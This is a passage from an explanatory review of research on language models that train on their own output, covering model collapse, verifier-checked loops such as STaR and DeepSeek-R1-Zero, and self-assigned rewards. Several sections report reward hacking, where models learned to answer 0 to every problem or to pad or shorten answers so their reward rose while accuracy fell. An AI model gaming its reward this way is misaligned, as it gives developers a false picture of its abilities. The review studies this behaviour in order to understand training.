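Further training can damage a model whatever the data, for example if the learning rate is too high. To check for this, Nakamura and colleagues trained the original models on a billion tokens from OLMo-2's second-stage training mixture, with the same settings. The 7B model's average score rose to 60.6, compared with 59.7 on the same tests after one round of training on its own text. The 13B model's average stayed at 65.3, compared with 64.5 after training on its own text. Perplexity improved for both models after training on the real data and got worse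 after training on their own text. The generated text was therefore at fault, though a small part of the 13B model's loss may come from the extra training itself, because its average also fell, to 65.1, when it trained on another billion tokens of its original pretraining mixture.

The researchers then tried filtering three billion tokens generated by the 7B model, keeping the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity according to the model itself. After one round, the benchmark averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5, respectively, compared with 59.5 without a filter and 59.9 for the original model. Keeping the middle third therefore avoided the loss on the benchmarks but produced no gain, and perplexity on the pretraining data got worse with all three filters. A model's own perplexity measures how typical a text is of that model and is a poor guide to whether the text is true or useful.

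Nakamura and colleagues tested whether a lack of variety was the cause, and found no consistent link between the diversity of the generated texts and benchmark scores. They measured diversity by converting the texts into vectors that represent their meaning and calculating how similar the texts were on average. This average could easily miss the disappearance of a few rare subjects, so the result counts against a general sameness more than against the loss of rare content.

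Text quality is a more likely explanation. The researchers had GPT-4o compare samples of generated and original text as pretraining material. When the 7B model generated text from empty prompts, GPT-4o preferred the original 86% of the time in the first round and 98% in the third. With 64-token prompts, which kept the model closer to human text, that preference rose only from 79% to 84%, and benchmark scores fell less. But perplexity was slightly worse with those prompts, so judged quality doesn't fully explain the results.

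Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the self-improvement reported in other studies probably comes from human-designed methods for producing and selecting the data, though their own experiments don't test such methods. Their experiments do show that a model can be reasonably good and still produce unchecked output that isn't worth training on, at least up to 13 billion parameters, which is far smaller than leading models.

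### Fresh data and outside checks

More recent theory looks for the point at which decline turns into improvement. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analyse a very simple language model that learns the probability of each next token by counting. In every round, a share α of its data is fresh human text and the rest comes from the previous model. The expected squared error Rₜ then follows an exact rule:

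Rₜ = (n₀/nₜ) R₀ + ((nₜ − 1)/nₜ)(1 − α)² Rₜ₋₁

where nₜ is the size of the dataset in round t. The first term is new sampling error, which a bigger dataset reduces. The second is the part of the old model's error that carries over, and fresh data reduces that.

If the dataset stays the same size, the model never beats the original, which was trained only on human data. For a large dataset, its error settles at about 1/(α(2 − α)) times the original error, where α is the share of fresh human data. That is 5.3 times with 10% fresh data and 1.3 times with 50%. If the dataset instead grows by more than this factor each round, every model is better than the last. With 10% fresh data, this takes a lot of new human text, since 10% of a dataset enlarged more than 5.3-fold is already more than half the size of the original one. Slower growth also eventually brings the error to zero, as long as the fresh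 share doesn't shrink toward zero and the dataset grows without limit.

The fresh information can reach a model indirectly, through other models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, study groups of models that train on one another's output. A model can learn from other models without collapsing if each of them gets data, perhaps through several intermediaries, from a stable source such as human data. But if any of them belongs to a group that is cut off from all such sources, the model collapses too, even if it also learns from a stable source.

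A verifier can take the place of fresh answers. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) returns to linear regression and adds a verifier with access to the correct values. The model generates answers with random noise, and the verifier accepts those within a distance δ of the correct value. If the noise is spread much more widely than δ, the accepted answers lie almost evenly around the correct value, whatever the model's error, and training on them pulls the model towards that value. If this continues, the contribution of the original error shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

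If the noise is small compared with the model's error, the verifier mostly accepts cases that the model already gets nearly right, and training on them teaches it little. Varied attempts are therefore useful when a reliable verifier checks them. A stricter verifier isn't always better, because it accepts fewer examples. When training updates only some of the weights, making the verifier stricter first lowers the error and then raises it. The theory assumes that the verifier judges every answer exactly.

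Experiments on language models suggest that the choice of problems matters as well. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on accumulated synthetic problems and estimated its mastery of mathematical skills. Some strong skills, such as handling data and money, improved, while weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling, got weaker. A model that chooses its own practice problems seems to write more of the kinds it already solves well.

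The researchers then generated problems that targeted each model's weak skills and kept those on which the model's plausible answers disagreed. A stronger outside model provided checked answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 71.1 to 72.9. Training on human data raised it to 71.9, and a simpler way of generating problems raised it to 71.5. All the synthetic methods got their answers from the same outside model, so the lead over the simpler method comes from better problems. The gain over the original model may partly be distillation from the outside model.

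Selecting which synthetic data to keep can also cause the collapse it is supposed to prevent. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, consider a hospital that can't share patient records and judges synthetic records by how closely they resemble those of its own patients. Every record it keeps may look realistic, but patients unlike its own gradually disappear from the data.

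They work this out for a bell curve with accumulating data. With 200 new samples per round and no selection, the curve keeps about 99% of its variance on average, however long the loop runs. If each round keeps only the samples closest to some preferred point, the mean moves to that point and the variance falls to zero, even though all the original data is still there. The decline follows a power law, fast at first and then slow. In their experiments, several institutions reduced the loss by building a shared reference without exchanging raw records.

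## Experiments that check answers against an outside standard

Training on unchecked output tends to make a language model worse. Results are much better when people supply the problems and a program checks the answers, either by comparing them with known answers or by running code against tests. In the best-known case, accuracy on a mathematics competition rose about fivefold in one training run. But accurate checking doesn't guarantee steady progress, and researchers disagree about whether the training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

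### STaR

The researchers behind *STaR* had many questions with known answers but almost no written reasoning to go with them, so they had a model write the reasoning. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and repeated four steps:

1. The model sees about ten worked examples, then reasons its way to an answer for every training question.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that ended in the correct answer.
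3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The program keeps the successful attempts and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything the program kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

The model gets hints because a pass-or-fail filter leaves it nothing to learn from on questions it never gets right. Without hints, the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. On addition, the model without hints did poorly with numbers of each length until it was good at adding numbers one digit shorter. With hints, its accuracy at adding two-digit numbers rose from under 1% to 32% in one round. After 16 rounds, it was 89.5% accurate at adding numbers of up to five digits.

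| Test | GPT-J shown worked examples | GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | STaR without hints | STaR with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 36.6% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, the result almost equalled the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model about 30 times larger. But each question has five choices, so a model with no valid reasoning still gets about a fifth of them right by chance, and the filter keeps the faulty reasoning behind those answers. Sampling more varied answers produced more correct answers with faulty reasoning, and on addition the model's written steps became nonsense. The loop also needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving even on arithmetic.

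### ReST-EM

Singh and colleagues ran a loop called ReST-EM on PaLM 2 models. It follows the same cycle as STaR, but the model writes dozens of solutions per problem and gets no hints. When the researchers tried hints, the model produced many more solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. STaR used hints and sampled far fewer solutions per problem, probably because its model, GPT-J, was too weak to find many sound solutions by sampling.

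The "EM" in ReST-EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. Here, the first step weights the model's solutions by their reward, and the second fits the model to the weighted solutions. If both steps were exact, the model's likelihood of success on the training problems could never fall from one round to the next. This guarantee doesn't cover new problems, which is why scores on the APPS programming test could fall in the second round even as training performance kept rising.

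Test accuracy rose moderately, by 5.9 percentage points on MATH for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the largest, and by 5.6 and 6.4 points on APPS. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions helped less, but the comparison was a little unfair because the human data usually had one solution per problem and the model could supply up to ten. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on about 5,000 MATH questions, with one solution per question from each source. The model's solutions still worked better, perhaps because they were closer to its usual output. In this experiment, "beyond human data" means that the model's solutions were better training material than human ones for problems people had already solved.

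They also tested whether repeating the loop works better than sampling more solutions in a single round. One round with three times as many sampled solutions brought the largest model to 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Later rounds seem to add something that more sampling from the base model doesn't, but the difference is small, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat their runs and measure the random variation.

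### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

STaR and ReST-EM collect a whole dataset before each round of training. Reinforcement learning updates the model after every small batch of answers, so it can go through thousands of short rounds. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned to reason this way. The developers started from their base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

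At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran the code for a programming problem. The model also earned a reward for placing its reasoning between the right markers, but nothing judged the reasoning itself. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against the others for the same question:

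Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and answers with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If the reward counts only correctness and 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an Aᵢ of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is right, it gets +3.87, so GRPO reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare.

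The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scores well below both figures. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written soon after the model's release, gives the single-answer score as 71.0%, so older accounts may differ from the revised paper.

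The model's answers grew much longer during training. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and it suddenly began writing "wait" far more often. Some of the improvement came from the extra computation in these longer answers. When the developers doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 steps, accuracy and length both jumped.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned its reasoning without human demonstrations, although its pretraining data contained plenty of human reasoning. Such training can be narrow. The model performed less well at writing and open-ended questions, which its rewards didn't cover. It also mixed English and Chinese within one answer, and its reasoning was hard to read.

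### Addition from 16 digits to 100

In these experiments, the problem set stayed the same while the model improved. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) instead made the problems slightly harder each round, which produced the clearest case of one round building on another.

The researchers trained small language models with 14 million parameters from scratch. In the simplest arithmetic task, the models added numbers written backwards, with the units first, so that they could carry digits as they wrote. The initial data consisted of 2 million correct sums with up to 16 digits. In each round, the current model answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer than before. The researchers added all its answers, right or wrong, to the training data and trained the model on the old and new data together.

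A model that has learned to add 16-digit numbers can usually add 17-digit numbers too, and training on its 17-digit answers prepares it for 18. By repeating this process, Lee and colleagues trained models to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The original model could handle only slightly longer sums than those in its training data, so the process produced a large new ability rather than just making an existing one more reliable.

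Addition in the usual order was harder, and without a filter the models got worse after a few rounds. Most of the wrong answers were too short, so the researchers discarded answers that were much shorter than the longest one in the same batch. After 60 rounds with this filter, a model that started with sums of up to 10 digits was still more than 98% accurate on sums of up to 70 digits.

For multiplication, the researchers trained five models and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. This raised the accuracy of the training data for 5-by-6-digit problems from 31% to 93.3%. Over 31 rounds, this vote and the length filter together took the models from multiplying 5-digit numbers to multiplying 9-digit numbers nearly perfectly.

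Neither filter compares an answer with the truth. The outside help was the correct starting data, which stayed in the training mixture, and the researchers' choice of which problems came next. They also tried a real verifier on mazes, where a program can easily check a proposed path. Checking that every move was legal helped much more than checking only that the path ended in the right place. Agreement among three models worked about as well as the full check.

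After more rounds, the models could also handle several extra digits at once, so Lee and colleagues made later rounds add several digits at a time. This cut the number of rounds needed for 10-by-10-digit multiplication from 41 to 19. But the researchers chose the size of each increase by testing the model against correct answers, which a developer working on unsolved problems would not have.

Errors could build up too. Models became more likely to repeat mistakes they had trained on. When the researchers deliberately added enough wrong answers, accuracy at the next length collapsed. Models tolerated more of these errors after 20 rounds than after five.

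Addition is almost ideal for this method because one rule covers numbers of every length and the number of digits measures difficulty exactly. When a task lacks these advantages, the method may fail at the first step. The researchers note that models trained on multiplication without written intermediate steps don't generalise well enough to start the loop. They also acknowledge that nobody has a comparable measure of difficulty for most real mathematics or language tasks.

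### A programming model that improved and then collapsed

Self-training with a real correctness check can also reverse its early gains. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on competitive programming, with a reward of 1 for code that passed the tests and 0 for code that didn't. Pass@1, the success rate of a single attempt, rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200.

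Reward hacking doesn't explain this decline, because the measured reward fell along with the real quality, whereas under reward hacking it would have stayed high. The usual kind of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses one skill while learning another, doesn't explain it either, because the type of task never changed. Lin calls it over-optimisation. On this account, early training strengthens useful behaviours the model already had, but further training narrows it to a few brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards, at the expense of its general programming ability.

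A standard defence against forgetting is to penalise the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. Lin tried this in three consecutive training periods of 50 steps. The model ended them at 7%, 10% and 8% with a constant penalty, and at 6%, 75% and 22% without one. This supports the view that ordinary forgetting isn't the cause. Lin did not track the variety of the model's programs during training, so a narrowing of that variety remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

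Once almost every program fails, a pass-or-fail reward gives the model very little to learn from. Lin restarted training from three saved versions of the model and ran each for 20 steps. The versions from steps 50 and 100 finished at 81% and 77%, but the version from step 150 finished at zero.

Lin then tested two remedies in chains of ten 20-step campaigns. One was early stopping, which carried forward the best version from each campaign and ended the next campaign three steps after the step at which the previous one had peaked. The other was to switch from REINFORCE, a simple algorithm, to GRPO, which compares answers within a group.

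| Method | Average pass@1 after ten campaigns | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

Both remedies preserved more of the model's ability, but the untrained model scored 25.0% in a separate evaluation, so none of these averages shows a net gain. The typical drop within a campaign was almost the same under GRPO (16.5 points) as under REINFORCE (17.6), but less of the progress disappeared between campaigns under GRPO. Adding early stopping to GRPO helped in two runs, but in the third the model's score fell from 35% to zero during the last campaign. Such falls are hard to catch in time, because under REINFORCE an average of 78% of the drop happened in a single step.

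The 200-step result comes from one run, and the scores are noisy. The model from step 150, which had apparently collapsed, scored 41% at the start of its new campaign. Models that had been through five campaigns averaged 12.3% on one held-out set of Python problems but 41.5% on another. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same two sets, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. The collapse appeared repeatedly during training, but it is less clear how much lasting damage it did.

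It is also avoidable. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept a high score through 10,400 training steps. It was a much larger model and, judging by its published settings, trained on about 200,000 questions, while Lin's campaigns had 50 training problems each. Because of these differences, we can't tell which safeguard mattered most, but the results show that a correct reward alone doesn't determine whether training is stable.

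### Whether RLVR adds ability

Even when training stays stable, a higher pass@1 doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. The usual test compares the trained model with its base model on pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a model that succeeds on only 2% of attempts at a problem has a 99.4% chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

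Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, on a test with two problems, a model might solve the first on 20% of attempts and the second on 2% before training. After training, it might solve the first on 95% of attempts and never solve the second.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 47.5% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this kind of pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) did better than their base models when both had few attempts, but the base models caught up when both had many. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on, and the base models could already generate the trained models' solutions. Six popular RLVR algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model better at finding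 solutions that its base model could already generate, which agrees with the theory of sharpening.

Singh and colleagues, however, found that ReST-EM improved their largest PaLM 2 model at every k they tested, though usually most at k = 1. There are also three objections to taking the base models' success at large k as proof that RLVR adds nothing.

Some of this success may come from guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would include the right answer for about 23% of the problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that check the reasoning as well as the answer and are more favourable to RLVR. Guessing is also a problem for the paper's own tests, where three of the five starting models had a pass@256 of 20% or less on AIME 2025. Language models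 don't guess uniformly, but scores this low are weak evidence of what a model can solve.

Another objection is that the models may not have trained for long enough. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve. But more steps alone aren't enough, since Yue and colleagues saw that range shrink during training and Lin saw accuracy collapse.

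The last objection concerns the hardest problems. If all the answers in a GRPO group are wrong, every reward equals the group's average, so every Aᵢ is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing. With groups of G answers, the chance of getting both right and wrong ones is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

A group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing at least one correct answer when the model solves the problem once in 100 attempts, and a 1.6% chance when it does so once in 1,000. RLVR therefore trains mostly on problems that the base model already solves fairly often. Its failure to expand what a model can do may come from this way of choosing problems, not from a fundamental limit of reinforcement learning.

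### Helping a model with problems it never solves

Cai and colleagues tried to overcome this with a curriculum of three rounds. At the start of each round, they let the model attempt every training problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the edge of what the model could solve. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then trained it with GRPO on problems matched to its current level.

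They applied this to five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases across the five models, the starting model failed to solve a test problem in 256 attempts. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these. The total number of unsolved cases fell by only 188, so the trained models failed in 38 cases where the starting models had succeeded.

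The averages hide large differences between models. Ordinary RLVR raised the pass@256 of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. On the MATH problems, it cut a Llama 3.1 model's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%, while the curriculum raised it to 88.0%. Whether RLVR expands or narrows the range of problems a model can solve therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

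Failing a problem 256 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 independent failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. For some of the newly solved problems, training may only have made rare successes more common.

The curriculum is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be part of a process that extends a model's range. It is weaker evidence for self-training, because the teacher's solutions bring in reasoning from outside, though far less than ordinary distillation does. The researchers compared the full curriculum only with the starting models and ordinary RLVR. They did not test the teacher's solutions alone, so their results can't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

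### Where the improvement lies

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) approached the dispute differently in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, by looking for the exact choices that make a trained model better. They compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version they had trained using GRPO. The training had raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The researchers ran the base model and the trained model side by side to generate each solution. They used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but pass@1 rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

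About a third of the gain came from the first word. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model start the same way raised its pass@1 to 13.2%. The later choices mattered more, and the researchers could not reproduce them with simple rules for inserting words such as "wait". Using the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, gave a pass@1 of only 14.7%.

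Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening directly, using a sampling method that favours whole answers with a high probability under the base model. This raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points on the easier MATH problems but did not consistently improve it on AIME. At least on hard problems, then, reinforcement learning did more than make the base model's most probable answers more frequent.

These results suggest a position between the two sides. The base model could carry out most of the reasoning, but it often failed to make the choices that led to a solution. Changing a few tokens can have a large effect because everything after them depends on them. The combined solutions were almost twice as long as the base model's. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, since the base model might occasionally make the same choices given enough attempts.

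The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. This suggests that a model could keep some of the range it loses in training without giving up its higher accuracy. However, the method has to run both models at every token, so it is more useful for studying the improvement than as a practical replacement for training.

### Tasks without a cheap verifier

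When people provide only the problems and a program only checks the answers, the source of an improvement is fairly easy to identify. During reinforcement learning, no human or stronger model showed DeepSeek-R1-Zero how to solve its training problems, so its improvement must have come from its own attempts, the results of the checks and what it had learned in pretraining. This design is therefore a good test of whether self-training can work at all.

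Checking answers against an outside standard works for only a small part of what people do with language models. An answer key exists only for problems someone has already solved. Program tests and checkers for formal proofs or mazes don't need a known solution, so they can also guide work on new problems. But someone still has to state precisely what counts as success. There is no comparable check for whether an essay is insightful, legal advice is sound or a research plan is worth pursuing.

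DeepSeek ran into this limit when it turned the same base model into a general assistant, DeepSeek-R1. For questions without a checkable answer, the developers trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by another of their models, and a second on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. They used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

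## Experiments in which the model sets its own reward

Where no outside check exists, researchers can still supply the problems and train the model on a self-assigned reward, computed from its own answers or judgements. In several experiments, this worked about as well for the first few hundred steps as training on true labels. But when training continued on a large set of problems, the models usually learned to raise the reward without getting more answers right.

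### Votes, confidence and self-judgement

The simplest self-assigned reward is a majority vote. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model write n solutions y₁, …, yₙ to each problem and rewarded every solution that reached the most common final answer:

r(yᵢ) = 1 if a(yᵢ) = â, and 0 otherwise

where a(yᵢ) is the final answer in solution yᵢ and â is the most frequent final answer among the n solutions. The formula needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics much better than essays.

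Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens, so they don't need comparable answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them alongside majority voting. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a solution, and another averages the logarithms of those probabilities. A third rewards low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about each next token. The fourth, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from all being equal. All four give the highest rewards to text that the model already favours.

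A model can also grade its own work in words, which extends the idea to open-ended tasks. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) made this approach well known. In that paper, one model wrote responses, judged them and trained on those judgements.

### How wrong labels can still teach

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the majority vote over 32 solutions per problem as the reward, then tested it on competition problems outside the training set. Its peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training. When the training problems came from MATH or from older AIME competitions, it did about as well as a model trained on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the final performance that true answers gave.

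A higher score for a Qwen model on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics from the reward. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025. Qwen may have seen MATH-500 during pretraining. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model did so in 3.8%.

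Majority labels are also often wrong, but most of the rewards based on them can still be right. In one run that the review describes, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a problem. Three reach the same wrong answer, one reaches the right answer, and the other 12 reach various other wrong answers, none of which gets more than two votes. The label is then the wrong answer with three votes, so those three solutions wrongly get a reward of 1 and the right one wrongly gets 0. The other 12 correctly get 0, so 75% of the rewards are right.

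This arithmetic overstates how good the reward is. Giving every solution a 0 would be right 15 times out of 16 and would teach the model nothing. GRPO, which compares each reward with the group's average, would give each of the three leading solutions a score of +2.08 and the right one −0.48, the same as the other wrong solutions, so this problem, taken alone, would push the model towards the wrong answer.

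Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that problems affect the model jointly, because training adds up the changes computed from a whole batch and applies the total to one set of weights. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The effect of errors therefore depends on whether errors from different problems push the weights in the same direction. If they don't, they mostly cancel. Going from one problem to 256 multiplies a shared signal by 256, but the typical size of unrelated errors by only 16, the square root of 256.

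To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated how each solution would change the weights, so that they could compare different rewards on identical solutions. They report the cosine between the expected change under each reward and the expected change under true labels. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones. For majority voting it was 1, within the margin of error, on all five models they tested. They also corrupted the true rewards on purpose, either at random or by a rule that flipped the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

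| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Cosine with true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |

(Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.) Errors that followed a shared rule ruined the direction, while the same share of random errors left it intact. In the first training batch of a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

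This explains the early gains well, but training on majority votes isn't equal to training on true labels, even if every update goes in the right direction. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 with true labels. When the model could vote over 64 answers, the gains were only 2.6 and 9.9 points. Training on majority votes had mostly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would already have chosen by a vote, as the theory of sharpening predicts. The errors from successive steps were also slightly aligned, so they would not cancel completely over a longer run. The explanation also depends on errors being specific to each problem, so trouble is likely wherever a model applies one misconception to many problems.

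### Agreement without accuracy

When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on DAPO, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while its reward jumped. This is reward hacking. The reward formula allows this because a model that gives the same answer to every question agrees with itself perfectly and earns the full reward. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question. Training for more than two passes through MATH also ended in collapse.

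*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) warned that a model could fool a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B did this when trained on science questions. At step 846, the model still reasoned sensibly. It correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Every response in the group gave the same answer, so the reward was 1.

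The damage can also be less obvious. *From the Inside Out* (2026) tracks Qwen2.5-7B as it trained on AIME 2024 problems. Agreement among its answers rose much faster when rewards came from majority votes than when they came from true labels, but accuracy did not benefit. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study of three models in which ordinary accuracy held steady or rose, even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%.

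Models can also raise a confidence reward by changing the length of their answers or repeating phrases. One such reward is the probability of the whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 35% for a 10-token answer and less than 0.003% for a 100-token one. He et al. found that training on this product made answers too short. Rewards based on average entropy or average log-probability made them too long, because a model can lower its average uncertainty by repeating predictable phrases. Training with self-certainty or majority voting got worse more slowly. Rahman et al., who tested more models and subjects, found that training with self-certainty collapsed in every setting, while majority voting helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining.

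Zhang and colleagues tried to make the shortcut harder by rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer. At each step of a solution, their method checks which of the sampled final answers the model assigns the highest probability. A solution earns more reward if its own answer ranks first early and stays there, with a bonus for unusual steps. On MATH-500, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model scored 51.2% when trained this way and 51.8% when trained with true labels. But if every sampled solution gave the answer 0, that answer would rank first at every step, and the consistency score would still be perfect.

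### How long the gains last

He and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect an early rise and a later fall. Let p be the probability that the model reaches the majority answer to some problem. If training fully optimised the majority-vote reward at each step, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

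With β = 1, each step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.7. An answer that starts with 3 of 16 votes goes from 19% to 39%, 63%, 82% and 93% in four steps, whether or not it is right. A real training step produces only part of this change. The analysis also treats each problem separately, so it leaves out the benefit of training on other problems, which Wilson and colleagues measured.

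He et al. used a confidence reward to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 problems, one at a time. The correctness of the model's most likely answer changed in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred. On the full DAPO set, they tried adjusting batch size, temperature and other settings, but none of the changes prevented eventual decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

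The rewards become less accurate as a model becomes more consistent. In the earlier example, suppose the wrong answer grows from 3 votes to 12, while the right answer still has one vote and the other three are scattered. Only 3 of the 16 rewards are then correct. *Checking the Checkers* cites a majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

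He and colleagues saw no collapse over 600 steps when they trained on 32 or 128 problems, but training did collapse with sets of 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a small set soon gives the same answer every time it attempts a given problem, so all the rewards in a group are equal and the model can learn nothing more from them. Even when He and colleagues picked 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, the model improved on other competition problems.

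This makes majority voting useful for adapting a model to a particular set of unlabelled problems just before it answers them. The review cites a rise in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. But majority voting is safe only because the model soon stops learning from it, so it can't drive open-ended improvement.

How much a model gains before then depends on whether its confident answers were right to begin with. He and colleagues test for this by training a model briefly on majority votes and recording the step at which the share of correct rewards falls below 1%. Across seven models from three families, those that took longer to reach that point also gained more from ordinary training on true answers, and the test needed less than a fifth as many tokens as that training. They describe the test as label-free, but it needs the true answers to determine which rewards are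 correct.

Earlier training on outside data can affect how well a model learns from majority votes among its own answers. In several of Rahman and colleagues' experiments, a Llama 3.2 base model with 3 billion parameters failed to learn this way. It learned best after further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuning on 43,500 problems with full written reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same solutions without the reasoning was not enough. The self-assigned reward relied on abilities the model had gained from other people's data and other models' reasoning.

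### Paying for rare answers

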